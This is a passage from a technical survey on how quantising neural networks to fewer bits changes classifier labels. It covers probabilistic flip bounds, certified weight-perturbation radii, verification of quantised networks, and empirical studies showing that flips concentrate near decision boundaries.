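Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with the given variance, which makes it loose for sums of many small errors. With 15 inputs of size 1, ‖x‖² is also 15, and the sum of the 16 errors is close to normally distributed. At a margin of 0.1, the normal approximation gives a flip probability of about 0.04, while the Chebyshev bound is 0.17. One more bit reduces the normal estimate to about 0.0003 and the bound to 0.042. At a margin of 1, a flip is impossible because the largest possible shift is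 0.4.

### Averages and near-ties

The published theorem averages the bound over all inputs, which makes it sensitive to near-ties. Suppose 999 of 1,000 test inputs have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.01, with the same step and input length as before. For that one input the formula gives 16.7, which is too large to be a probability but still counts in the average. The average is 0.018, and that input accounts for 91% of it. If the inputs are spread continuously across the boundary, the true average of 1/m² is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. Sakr and colleagues estimate the average from data, which gives a finite number as long as no sampled input lies exactly on the boundary.

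Capping each input's bound at 1/2 fixes this, because by symmetry no input's flip probability can exceed 1/2. The average in the example then falls to 0.0022.

Sakr and colleagues tested the theorem on a breast tumour classifier. With 6-bit weights, 5-bit inputs were required under the probability bound to keep the error rate at or below 0.06, and a simulation also met this target at 5 bits. According to their energy model, using these bit widths with 10-bit training updates took 5.3 times less energy than using 16 bits throughout.

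They also derived a worst-case bound, which required only 4 bits. It is less cautious than the probabilistic bound because it covers only inputs with a margin of at least 1, and because the calculation used the average length of the inputs instead of the largest. *Analytical Guarantees for Reduced Precision Fixed-Point Margin Hyperplane Classifiers* (Sakr, 2017) extends both bounds to classifiers with curved boundaries. The worst-case version again does not cover inputs with smaller margins, whose labels are the most likely to change.

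### One fixed rounding is not random

A finished network's weights and grid are fixed, so rounding either changes a given input's label or does not. The flip probability describes what to expect before anyone checks where the weights lie on the grid. For the cat with a 9 g heart and a body weight of 2.3 kg, the bound on this probability is 0.11 for a step of 0.02 and 0.027 for a step of 0.01. But both steps round the classifier to the same three parameters, and the cat keeps its label.

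All inputs also share the same rounding errors, so flips tend to occur together. In the two-weight classifier, for example, every flip went from A to B. The flip rate averaged over many roundings with fresh random errors would satisfy the bound, but the rate for a single rounding can be much lower or higher.

The assumption fails badly when the grid is coarse compared with most of the weights. Consider a classifier with 1,000 weights of 0.02, all multiplying inputs of 1, and a bias of −0.5 kept at full precision. One further weight of 4 multiplies an input of zero but sets the 4-bit step to 0.57. The score is 19.5, and the bound on the flip probability is 3.6%. But all 1,000 small weights round to zero, so the score drops to −0.5 and the label flips. Each of these weights has a rounding error of exactly −0.02, so the errors are neither independent nor centred on zero.

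Sakr and colleagues defend the uniform-noise assumption as standard in signal processing and consistent with their experiments. Sakr and Shanbhag (2018), in *Per-Tensor Fixed-Point Quantization of the Back-Propagation Algorithm*, consider it most useful when little is known about the distribution of the numbers being rounded. That makes it reasonable to use for choosing bit widths in advance. Once the network is quantised, running it on the test inputs gives the flip rate directly.

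### Choosing bit widths for a deep network

Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag (2017), in *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to deep networks. Sakr and Shanbhag, in *An Analytical Method to Determine Minimum Per-Layer Precision of Deep Neural Networks*, outline the proof, which follows the linear case. Let a be the class with the highest score and d_b its lead over a rival class b. To first order, the rounding error in weight i changes this lead by eᵢ · ∂d_b/∂wᵢ. Applying the variance, symmetry and Chebyshev steps to each rival and adding up the results gives

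P(flip) ≤ (Δ²/24) · Σ_b [ Σᵢ (∂d_b/∂wᵢ)² / d_b² ]

For a linear classifier the squared derivatives add up to ‖x‖² + 1, and the earlier formula returns. Activations contribute a second term of the same form. Averaging over a sample of inputs gives

mismatch probability ≤ Δ_W² · E_W + Δ_A² · E_A

where Δ_W and Δ_A are the steps for weights and activations. The factors E_W and E_A, called noise gains, contain everything that does not depend on the steps. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, supplies the derivatives, so nobody has to simulate the quantised network. Despite the word "guarantees" in the 2017 title, the result depends on random errors and, in this derivation, on a linear approximation, so it does not prove that any particular network keeps its labels.

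The formula is most useful for distributing bits among layers. A network with five layers has ten bit widths to choose, one for the weights and one for the activations of each layer. If each can be anything up to 16 bits, there are about a million million combinations. Sakr and Shanbhag reduce these to a single choice by requiring every layer's weights and activations to contribute equally to the bound. A set of numbers with noise gain E then needs

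B = B_min + round(log₂ √(E / E_min))

bits, where E_min is the smallest gain and B_min is the number of bits given to the set that has it. The engineer raises B_min until the bound meets the target.

Suppose two layers have weight noise gains of 16 and 1, all weights lie between −1 and 1, and the target is a mismatch probability of at most 1%. The first layer needs log₂ √16 = 2 bits more than the second. The step is 0.0625 with 5 bits in the second layer and 0.0156 with 7 bits in the first. Each layer contributes 0.0039 to the bound, so the total is 0.0078, which meets the target. With equal bit widths, both layers would need 7 bits. If most of the weights are in the second layer, using 5 bits there saves nearly two sevenths of the memory.

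In their 2018 work on training, Sakr and Shanbhag applied this rule with a 1% target to four image classifiers, which they also trained with quantised numbers. Accuracy was at most 0.56 percentage points lower than with full-precision training. Removing one bit from every number left a noticeable gap in the training curves, so the allocation was close to the minimum. *Minimum Precision Requirements of Deep Neural Networks* (Shanbhag, Sakr and colleagues, 2020) reports that the bound predicts the minimum precision to within one or two bits, an error that matters much more at 4 bits than at 16.

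### A radius within which no flip can occur

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate a bound without using probabilities. For one input, they look for the largest ε such that the label stays the same even if every weight in a layer changes by up to ε in the most harmful direction. Finding the exact value is too slow for all but small networks, so they calculate a smaller value, called the certified radius, that is guaranteed to leave the label unchanged. To do this, they calculate upper and lower limits on the network's values from the changed layer through to the scores.

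In a small example, a network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two ReLU neurons whose weighted sums are 0.8 and 0.1. Class A's score is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, 0.9, and class B's score is always 0.5, so the label is A with a margin of 0.4. If each weight entering the neurons can change by up to ε, each weighted sum can change by up to 2ε.

At ε = 0.1 the first sum lies between 0.6 and 1.0. It is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so its neuron may be on or off. Weng and colleagues enclose the ReLU function between two parallel straight lines, because the extremes of a linear function are easy to calculate. For a sum that ranges from l below zero to u above it, both lines have slope u/(u − l), here 0.75, and the lower line passes through the origin. At a sum of −0.1 the lower line gives −0.075. Class A's score is therefore at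 least 0.6 − 0.075 = 0.525, which exceeds 0.5, so the label is certified.

At ε = 0.12 the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.461, so the certificate fails. Bisection between a value that works and one that fails gives a certified radius of 0.108. The label is actually safe up to ε = 0.15. The certified radius is smaller because the lower line drops below zero, which the output of a ReLU neuron never does.

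Since rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, the radius covers every grid with a step of up to 0.215. At a step of 0.2, the bound on the probability of a flip is 4.2% for this network, while the certificate rules out a flip, so the certificate is the better answer for such a small network.

Depth reverses this. Each further layer encloses more ReLU functions between lines, and the slack accumulates. The method also limits the scores of the two classes separately, so the lowest score for A and the highest for B may require contradictory weight changes. When several layers change at once, uncertain weights multiply uncertain activations, and the method falls back on simple intervals, which are looser still. (The printed formula for the lower limit in this case adds one error term that it should subtract. Used literally, it could certify labels that are not safe.)

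### What the radii imply for bit widths

Weng and colleagues calculated radii for the last four layers of a ten-layer, fully connected network, changing one layer at a time. The table shows their results for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and, for comparison, the weight changes made by an attack that gives chosen images a wrong label without changing the labels of others. The last column, added here, shows the bits needed to keep rounding within the radius if the largest weight is 1.

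| Layer changed | Certified radius | Largest weight change in the attack | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 19 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 16 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 7 |

The other three data sets show the same pattern, with radii of 0.012 to 0.035 in the last layer and 2 to 4 millionths in layer 7. Weng and colleagues attribute the decline to the looser limits, but also take it as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack sizes suggest that earlier layers are only mildly more vulnerable. From layer 10 to layer 7, the attack shrinks by a factor of 1.7 on MNIST and a little over 4 on the other data sets, or one to two bits. The radius shrinks by a factor of 4,000 to 9,000, or twelve to thirteen bits. The true tolerance could be well below the attack size, since the attack is not the smallest possible one, but most of the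 decline in the radius probably comes from the method.

A radius of two millionths is also only about thirty times the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on a number near 1. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that proofs of robustness to input changes usually assume exact arithmetic, which deployed networks do not use. Certificates for weight changes have the same problem if their proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and a very small radius leaves little margin for rounding error.

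Weng and colleagues choose the quantised weights by minimising the training loss, but limit how far each weight can move. Each layer's limit is a percentile, usually the median, of the certified radii for 100 training images. In an eight-layer network that reads house numbers (the SVHN data set), the limits raised test accuracy by around 10% compared with quantisation without them, and brought it close to the original network's accuracy. The exact percentile made little difference. In a six-layer network at 6 bits, limits within the range of the radii gave about 83% accuracy, while a limit of ten times the largest radius gave 76.1%.

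These results do not certify the quantised networks. Half of the 100 images have a radius below the median, and the calculation includes no other inputs. The condition is also hard to meet, because the 4-bit grid has nine values per layer and, with a radius like that of layer 7, every weight would have to lie within two millionths of one of them. The optimisation method keeps one copy of the weights within the limit and another on the grid, and pulls the two together without ensuring that they coincide. The radius evidently helps guide quantisation, perhaps because it discourages large weight changes in sensitive layers.

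A certificate has advantages when an input's radius is larger than half the rounding step. It needs no assumption about the errors, so it still holds when they are biased or correlated, as in the classifier with 1,000 small weights. It also covers a weight change chosen by an attacker, which a probability calculated for random errors does not. Like the guarantees for the cat classifier, it covers every sufficiently fine grid at once. A failed certificate is much less informative, since the input may still be safe, whereas the probability bound at least ranks such inputs by risk.

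### Training for tolerance

An engineer can also train a network to tolerate more rounding. In 2021, Tsai and colleagues did this by adding two penalties to the usual training loss. The first is an upper bound on how much weight changes of up to ε can reduce the true class's lead over a rival. When only one hidden layer changes, this bound is the product of ε, the total size of the values entering that layer, and norms of the weights in all later layers. The second penalty keeps the norms of all layers small, which their theory links to better performance on new data.

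They trained a four-layer digit classifier with ε = 0.01, then attacked its weights by moving them step by step in the direction that raised the loss. Summed over the range of attack sizes, the best network's accuracy was about twice that of a conventionally trained one. Under 2-bit quantisation, its accuracy fell about a third as much as the conventional network's. This is encouraging for such a coarse grid, but they measured accuracy on one easy data set, not how many labels changed.

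Doubling the weights in the last layer also doubles both the ε it can withstand and the rounding step, so a network can tolerate a larger ε without tolerating rounding to fewer bits. A fair comparison between two networks, or between two layers in Weng and colleagues' table, would divide the tolerated change by the largest weight. The results for Yayla and Kumar's 2026 loss function, which enlarges margins to protect labels against inverted bits, need the same check before they can be applied to rounding.

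Recent work on neural controllers, which output steering or braking commands instead of labels, starts with an allowed error and then chooses the network's precision to meet it. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, proves that the whole control system stays safe under errors up to a certain size in sensing, actuation and computation. Software then searches for a fixed-point version of the network that stays within this limit. Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, likewise choose a controller's precision to satisfy a given error bound with as few bits as possible. This is easier for a controller than for a classifier, because a slightly wrong steering angle can still be safe, whereas any error can change the label of an input at a decision boundary.

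## Input robustness after quantisation: strict proofs and weaker definitions

The guarantees described so far hold the input fixed and let the weights change. Most research on robust networks does the reverse: it fixes the weights and asks whether a small change to the input can change the label. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a radius r, if it gives every input within r of x the same label:

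∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ⟹ N(x′) = N(x)

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often defined as the largest change in any single input value. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 255, a radius of r = 1 allows every pixel to become one level lighter or darker. An attack is a search for an input within the radius that gets a different label.

A full-precision network that has been proved locally robust around an input x can lose this robustness when it is quantised, even if x keeps its label.

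### When a proof survives rounding

The region around x contains inputs that are closer to the boundary than x, and the proof shows only that their margins stay above zero. Let η be the largest change that rounding causes in any score, for any input in the region. Two scores can move at most 2η closer together, so the proof still holds for the quantised network if the smallest margin in the region exceeds 2η. If the smallest margin is 0.03 and η is 0.02, the scores could move 0.04 closer together, which is enough to change the label. A verification tool that calculates a lower limit on the margin is therefore more useful here than one that only reports whether the label can change.

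The two-weight classifier from the first section can lose its robustness in this way. At the input (0.6, 0.6), g is 0.04 before rounding and 0.01 after, so the label is A in both cases. Suppose each input value can change by up to 0.03. In the full-precision network, this lowers g by at most 0.03 × (0.62 + 0.47) = 0.0327, so every input in this range keeps the label A. In the quantised network, it can lower g by 0.033, which is more than 0.01, so the label can change. The full-precision network labels the input (0.57, 0.63) A, and the quantised one labels it B.

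Quantisation can also add robustness. At (0.6, 0.7), g is −0.007 before rounding and −0.04 after, so only the quantised network is robust for the same radius.

### Robustness and the number of bits

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) show in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that more bits do not always make a network more robust. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If the label depends on whether the value exceeds 0.3, only rounding to two digits changes the label. In the small network they built to demonstrate this, all weights are exact at every precision, so the irregularity comes entirely from rounding the intermediate results.

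They also measured the effect on a digit classifier with 890 neurons. For 244 images, they determined whether any change of one or two pixel levels could produce a wrong label. The last two columns compare each quantised network with the full-precision one.

| Bits | Accuracy | Robust | Lost robustness | Gained robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
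| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Full precision | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |

Most of the 25% loss at 6 bits is lost accuracy. The figures appear to count every wrongly labelled image as not robust. If so, the difference between the first two percentages is the share of images that the network labels correctly but whose label an attack can change. That share is 3.7% at 6 bits and 3.3% at full precision. At 6 bits it amounts to 9 images, so at least 52 of the 61 images that lost their robustness had a wrong label before any attack.

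At 9 and 10 bits, the proof for the full-precision network gave the wrong answer for only two of the 244 images. However, some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10.

Testing with attacks alone would have missed some failures. At 7 bits, a standard gradient-based attack found no adversarial example for about a tenth of the images that were not robust.

Giacobbe and colleagues used the same method on a network that predicts students' mathematics scores, looking for the largest difference in prediction between two students who differ only in gender. The largest difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average error was about the same at both precisions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change.

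### Proofs for the quantised network itself

The safest approach is to verify the network that will run. Giacobbe and colleagues did this with an SMT solver that reproduces the integer arithmetic exactly. The median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits and roughly doubled with each extra bit, reaching almost nine hours at 10 bits.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) give a theoretical reason for the difficulty in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. They prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Verifying a ReLU network in exact real arithmetic is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier.

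However, the proof does not apply to an ordinary 8-bit classifier, because it needs numbers whose bit width grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and conditions that combine individual bits of the outputs. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that most practical specifications do not need such conditions. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, so the search for one is in NP.

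The shape of the activation function is a more practical obstacle. ReLU consists of two straight lines, but its quantised version is a staircase with one step for each possible output value, so methods that rely on long straight pieces become very slow.

Henzinger and colleagues sped up the solver by first calculating the range of values each neuron can reach and deleting the cases that cannot occur. On a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, their tool reached a decision for all 99 images tested at r = 1 and for 54 of 97 at r = 4. The previous method, using the same underlying solver, decided 92 and 1, respectively. The median time for a decided image fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. These numbers include images for which the tool found an attack, so they measure the tool's speed, not the network's robustness.

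#### Training a network that is easier to verify

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, changed the training instead. Their method passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a neuron computes (2·x₁ − x₂ + 1)/4 and rounds down, where x₁ ranges from 3 to 5 and x₂ from 1 to 3. The sum in brackets lies between 4 and 10, so the result lies between 1 and 2.5 before rounding and between 1 and 2 after. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the method only needs to round the two ends of the range.

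At the last layer, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, the network is robust at that input. Training penalises any overlap between these ranges. Rounding has no useful derivative, so training uses a slope of 1 instead.

The ranges can overlap even when no attack exists, because each neuron's range ignores how its inputs depend on each other. When they do overlap, the verifier searches for an attack and, if it finds none, splits the input region in two and checks each half. A quantised input has finitely many possible values, so the splitting must end with a definite answer. However, Lechner and colleagues stopped after 20 seconds per image. The table gives the share of test images that 8-bit networks labelled correctly, and the share for which the correct label was also certified.

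| Data set | Accuracy | Certified, r = 1 | Certified, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), weaker weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |

The best earlier results at r = 4 were 53% for digits and 36% for clothing, but they came from smaller networks without this training and were measured on samples of the test images. Most of the improvement seems to come from training rather than the verifier. Splitting the regions reduced the share of undecided clothing images only from 19.23% to 18.51%.

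On colour photographs, the method produced networks that were accurate or certifiable, but not both. Lechner and colleagues found that the ranges of many neurons hit the limits of the 8-bit grid during training. The activation function is flat there, so the gradient is zero and the network stops learning.

#### Comparing the two networks directly

*CEG4N* (2022) treats robust quantisation as a search for the smallest network equivalent to the original. It first finds the fewest bits per layer for which both networks agree on a list of inputs, then uses a verifier to check whether they are equivalent. If they are not, the counterexample is added to the list and the search repeats. The verified region must lie away from the decision boundary, since any movement of the boundary inside it changes some labels.

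*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) discusses how hard it is to verify networks as deployed. *SimCert* (2026) covers probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original.

### Allowing a small share of label changes

Like strict parameter robustness, local robustness cannot hold at every input of a network that uses more than one label. Researchers have proposed several weaker definitions of robustness to input changes, and each can be adapted to changes in the weights.

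Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, allow some inputs in the region to get the wrong label, as long as their share stays below ε:

(volume of the region with the correct label) / (volume of the region) > 1 − ε

This suits random disturbances, such as a change in lighting, but it does not protect against an attacker, who can search for the remaining inputs.

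The relaxed question is still hard to answer exactly, as Huang and colleagues prove that it is PP-complete. PP is a class of problems that typically involve deciding whether more than half of all possibilities satisfy a condition, and it contains all of NP. But the relaxed definition makes it possible to estimate the answer by sampling. Their test draws random points from the region and passes the network if the share with the correct label exceeds 1 − ε by a small safety margin.

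The allowance is too small as printed, because the formula uses p(1 − p) as the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome instead of √(p(1 − p)). For ε = 0.01, the algorithm draws 891 points and accepts up to 7 wrong labels. A network that mislabels exactly 1% of the region should fail, but it would pass about a third of the time instead of the intended 0.1%. The experiments probably used this formula, since the published running times vary with ε in the same way as its sample sizes. The practical effect is limited, because a network that mislabels 2% of the region would pass only about 0.3% of the time. A simpler test avoids the problem. If 688 random points all get the correct label, the share of wrong labels is below 1% with 99.9% confidence.

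The weaker definition covers much larger regions. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a conventional verifier could rarely prove a radius above 2 pixel levels. At a radius of 18.49, about 70% of the regions passed the sampling test with ε = 0.001. Part of this gap exists because the radius the verifier can prove is smaller than the true safe radius.

Huang and colleagues also allow a set of acceptable labels, since a self-driving car that mistakes a car for a truck will still avoid it. For one photograph of a car, also accepting "truck" raised the radius from 26 to 42 at ε = 0.001.

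There are two ways to apply the definition to weights. The first replaces the region of inputs with the set of all weight changes up to δ and measures the share of them that flips the label of one input. If the changes are random, this share is the flip probability that Sakr and colleagues bound. The second is more useful for a finished network: the engineer draws inputs from those expected in use and counts how often the quantised and full-precision networks disagree. The full-precision label replaces the correct label, and the statistics stay the same. If none of 688 such inputs changes label, the flip rate is below 1% with 99.9% confidence.

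### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the network decline to answer. They write this answer as ⊥ and require that no two inputs within distance r of each other get different labels, unless at least one of them gets ⊥:

∀x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ r ⟹ N(x₁) = N(x₂) or N(x₁) = ⊥ or N(x₂) = ⊥

A network can satisfy this definition over the whole domain because a strip of abstentions separates the classes. To build the strip, Leino and colleagues calculate a Lipschitz constant Kᵢ for each class, an upper limit on how fast its score can change as the input moves. If j is the class with the highest score, the score for abstaining is

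y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r ]

The network abstains if y⊥ is above yⱼ. If every K is 1, the photograph with scores of 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and −2.0 for lorry has a y⊥ of 4.0 at r = 0.1, so the network answers "cat". At r = 0.2, y⊥ is 4.2 and the network abstains. When the network doesn't abstain, the underlying classifier is guaranteed to give the same label to every input within r. Calculating y⊥ with r/2 is enough to satisfy the definition for pairs of inputs up to r apart, because two inputs with different guaranteed labels must then be more than r apart.

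A network that always abstains would also satisfy the definition, so the useful measure is the share of test inputs with a correct and guaranteed label. On CIFAR-10, this share was 58.4% for changes of up to 36/255 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The underlying classifier was 77.0% accurate. A conventionally trained network was 85.7% accurate, but its Lipschitz constants were so large that none of its labels were guaranteed. Abstaining is therefore practical only if training keeps these constants small.

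For weight changes, 2η replaces (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r, so the network abstains unless its margin exceeds 2η. Every label it gives is then the same before and after quantisation. The condition works with the margin of either network, so the device can check it while running only the quantised one. CoMPAQt uses this kind of margin threshold to decide when an input needs more bits.

Finding η is again the difficulty, because a single value for the whole domain requires limits on the inputs and may be far too conservative for most of them.

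If the full-precision margin exceeds the sum of the two terms, (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r + 2η, both networks give the same label throughout the region. For the photograph with a margin of 0.3, the first term is 0.2 at a radius of 0.1, so η has to be below 0.05. The Lipschitz constants should come from the full-precision network, because if the quantised network also rounds its activations, its scores can jump when the input changes slightly, and no Lipschitz constant exists.

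### Guarantees only for confident inputs

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the ordinary labels but limit the guarantee to inputs whose confidence is above a threshold κ:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r and conf(x) > κ ⟹ N(x) = N(x′)

The condition applies if at least one of the two inputs is confident, so a confident input cannot have a neighbour with a different label, although two low-confidence neighbours can have different labels. The network's confidence must therefore be κ or below at any input within r of the boundary.

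The definition also allows a separate tolerance for each input value. For the cat classifier, errors of up to 0.5 g in heart weight and 0.1 kg in body weight change the logit by at most 0.156. The classifier therefore satisfies the definition with κ = 0.539, where confidence means the probability of the assigned label.

For larger networks, Athavale and colleagues give a verifier two copies of the network, one for each input, and replace the softmax function with a linear approximation that the verifier can handle. A binary search finds the lowest κ at which the verifier can prove robustness. The threshold κ is therefore part of the result, as σ is in margin-relaxed parameter robustness.

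The definition can be adapted to weights by giving the two copies the same input but different weights. If the second copy can have any weights within δ of the originals, a two-class network with a threshold of 0.5 has to meet the condition for margin-relaxed robustness with σ = κ − 0.5. If the second copy is one particular quantised network, the verifier only has to search over inputs.

A bound of η on each score change also gives a confidence threshold directly. If the confidence κ is above 0.5, the margin is at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), so any input with confidence above 1/(1 + e^(−2η)) keeps its label. With η = 0.4, the threshold is 0.69. With many classes, a threshold on the margin guarantees the label of more inputs, because confidence can be low even when the margin exceeds 2η.

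## Image classifiers: where the flips fall as bits are removed

A margin above 2η guarantees that a label survives quantisation, where η is the largest change in any score. Anyone who can run both networks can measure η for each test image. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports such measurements from 964,920 comparisons between an image classifier and its 8-bit version. The largest score change per image had a median of 0.0002, stayed below about 0.0145 in 99% of the comparisons and reached 0.159 in the worst one. A threshold based on the worst case would require a margin of 0.32, although 0.029 would be enough for 99% of the comparisons. (No label changed where the margin was more than twice that image's own η. This follows from the definition of η, so it only confirms that the measurements are consistent.)

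Kiseleva tested several small image classifiers, with between 8 and 2 bits per weight, to see whether test images with small margins change label first.

### What Kiseleva measured

The basic measurement is the flip rate on held-out images, which were used neither for training nor for choosing the bit width. Kiseleva also calculated the flip rate among the 20% of images with the smallest full-precision margins (the "lowest fifth"). A third measurement is the estimate, introduced earlier, of how far the decision boundary moves near each image.

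The last measurement compares maps of the boundary. A full map is impossible because an image has hundreds or thousands of input values, so Kiseleva chose two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images and laid a square grid over each. Every grid point is an artificial image, which the network labels. A grid cell belongs to the boundary map if its corners have more than one label. The Jaccard distance between the maps of the full-precision and quantised networks is

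J = 1 − (boundary cells in both maps) / (boundary cells in at least one map)

J is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that share no boundary cells. If each map has 100 boundary cells and they share 60, the two maps have 140 distinct boundary cells between them and J is 0.57.

### Flips by margin on CIFAR-10

The most informative results come from a small convolutional network trained on a 10,000-image subset of CIFAR-10. Kiseleva trained it three times from different random starting points and rounded only the weights. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

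| Bits | Flip rate, all images | Flip rate, lowest fifth | Flip rate, other images | Share of all flips in the lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | 0.02% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 4.8% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 19.4% | 40.8% |

The share of flips in the lowest fifth is 0.2 times the flip rate in that fifth, divided by the overall flip rate. At 4 bits, for example, it is 0.2 × 39.8 / 11.8, or about 0.67. The percentages are consistent with 2,000 test images per training run. If that number is right, the lowest fifth contained 203 of the 204 flips at 6 bits, 478 of 709 at 4 bits and 642 of 1,572 at 3 bits.

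Kiseleva repeated the 6-bit test on all of CIFAR-10 with a different small network, which was 70.0% accurate at full precision. As mentioned earlier, this network lost 0.29 points of accuracy while 5.3% of its labels changed. Labels changed for 24.5% of the images in the lowest fifth and 0.5% of the rest, so the lowest fifth contained about 92% of the flips.

Three training runs are enough to establish a contrast as large as 16.9% against 0.02%, but the exact rates are less certain. Another set of runs on the subset gave an overall flip rate of 3.7% at 6 bits instead of 3.4%. More accurate networks may also have fewer flips at the same number of bits, because a network that is often wrong probably has many near-ties. The network trained on the subset was only about 55% accurate, and even 70% is low for this data set, on which Leino and colleagues' conventionally trained network reached 85.7%.

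### Why the concentration weakens

Coarser rounding changes the margins more, so it also flips images further from the boundary. The flip rate in the lowest fifth cannot keep rising at the same pace. If the errors are random and symmetric, an image tied between two classes flips half the time, so at most half of the lowest fifth, or 10% of all images, can flip. At 3 bits, where 26.2% of all images flipped, this would limit the fifth's share of the flips to 38%. The actual share was slightly higher, at 41%, which is possible because with ten classes, more than one other class can overtake the original top class. The lowest fifth therefore had little room for more flips at 3 bits, and most further flips would have to come from other images.

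At 4 bits, the same calculation gives a limit of 85%, well above the actual 67%. This gap suggests that the original margin was becoming a poorer guide to the margin after rounding. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this directly for a network that chooses one of several options. At 8 bits, the original margins accounted for practically all the variation in the margins after rounding. At 3 bits they accounted for only 39%, and the originally preferred option's lead had also shrunk by about 1.2 on average.

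The number of bits a network can lose before this happens depends on the task. In *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026), a network decides whether a recording matches a claimed speaker. Trials far from the decision threshold rarely changed from right to wrong, even at 2 bits. That result excludes changes from wrong to right, so the total number of flips may have been higher.

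### A larger test on ImageNet

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) tested the same claim on four larger networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet data set. Rane quantised them to 8 bits with four widely used programs that prepare networks for phones and servers, then compared the labels that the quantised and original networks gave to 7,854 images.

Rane used the gap between the two highest probabilities instead of the margin between scores, and tested how well this gap separates flipped images from the rest. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped image has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen unflipped one. It is 0.5 if the gap is uninformative and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. Before the main experiments, Rane registered the prediction that AUROC would be at least 0.85 for every program's standard 8-bit method.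 The ranges below are across programs.

| Network | Flip rate | Loss of accuracy (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.4–8.1% | 0.15–1.9 | 0.90–0.97 |
| DeiT tiny | 3.7–9.7% | 0.06–0.8 | 0.92–0.96 |
| MobileNetV3 | 10.2–73.1% | 2.6–55.4 | 0.68–0.92 |
| EfficientNet B0 | 17.0–98.1% | 9.3–84.3 | 0.63–0.84 |

The prediction held for the first two networks but failed for the last two, which were designed for mobile devices and lost a lot of accuracy. In one 8-bit version of DeiT, 84% of the flips fell in the tenth of images with the smallest gaps. Almost a third of those images changed label, compared with about 0.6% of the rest.

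These results agree with Kiseleva's. Flips concentrate near the boundary when rounding changes the scores only slightly compared with typical margins, and spread out when it changes them more. The number of bits alone does not determine which pattern occurs. An 8-bit EfficientNet converted by one program changed 98% of its labels, while Kiseleva's 6-bit network on the full data set changed 5.3%. Rane's conversions also rounded the activations, and the programs differ in how they choose the grid.

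Even when accuracy holds, the margin shows which images are at risk of flipping but not which ones will flip. Most quantisation programs set the range of the activations by running the network on a few hundred sample images, a step called calibration. Rane built two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 with the same program but different calibration samples. The two versions gave different labels to 3.4% of the test images, almost as many as the 4.1% on which the first version differed from the original network.

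Rane's preprint also has a single author, and the test images come from only 20 of the 1,000 classes. But the controls are good. For example, 34 conversions that kept standard 32-bit arithmetic changed no labels, so the flips at 8 bits come from quantisation, not the conversion itself. The study did not go below 8 bits, so it cannot confirm Kiseleva's results at 4 and 3 bits.

*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared four measures of uncertainty on eight networks for images and text. The gap between the two highest probabilities best separated flipped from unflipped inputs in 27 of 30 comparisons. However, 226 flips on CIFAR-10 affected images whose gap was above 0.95, and all of them came from one program's 8-bit conversion.

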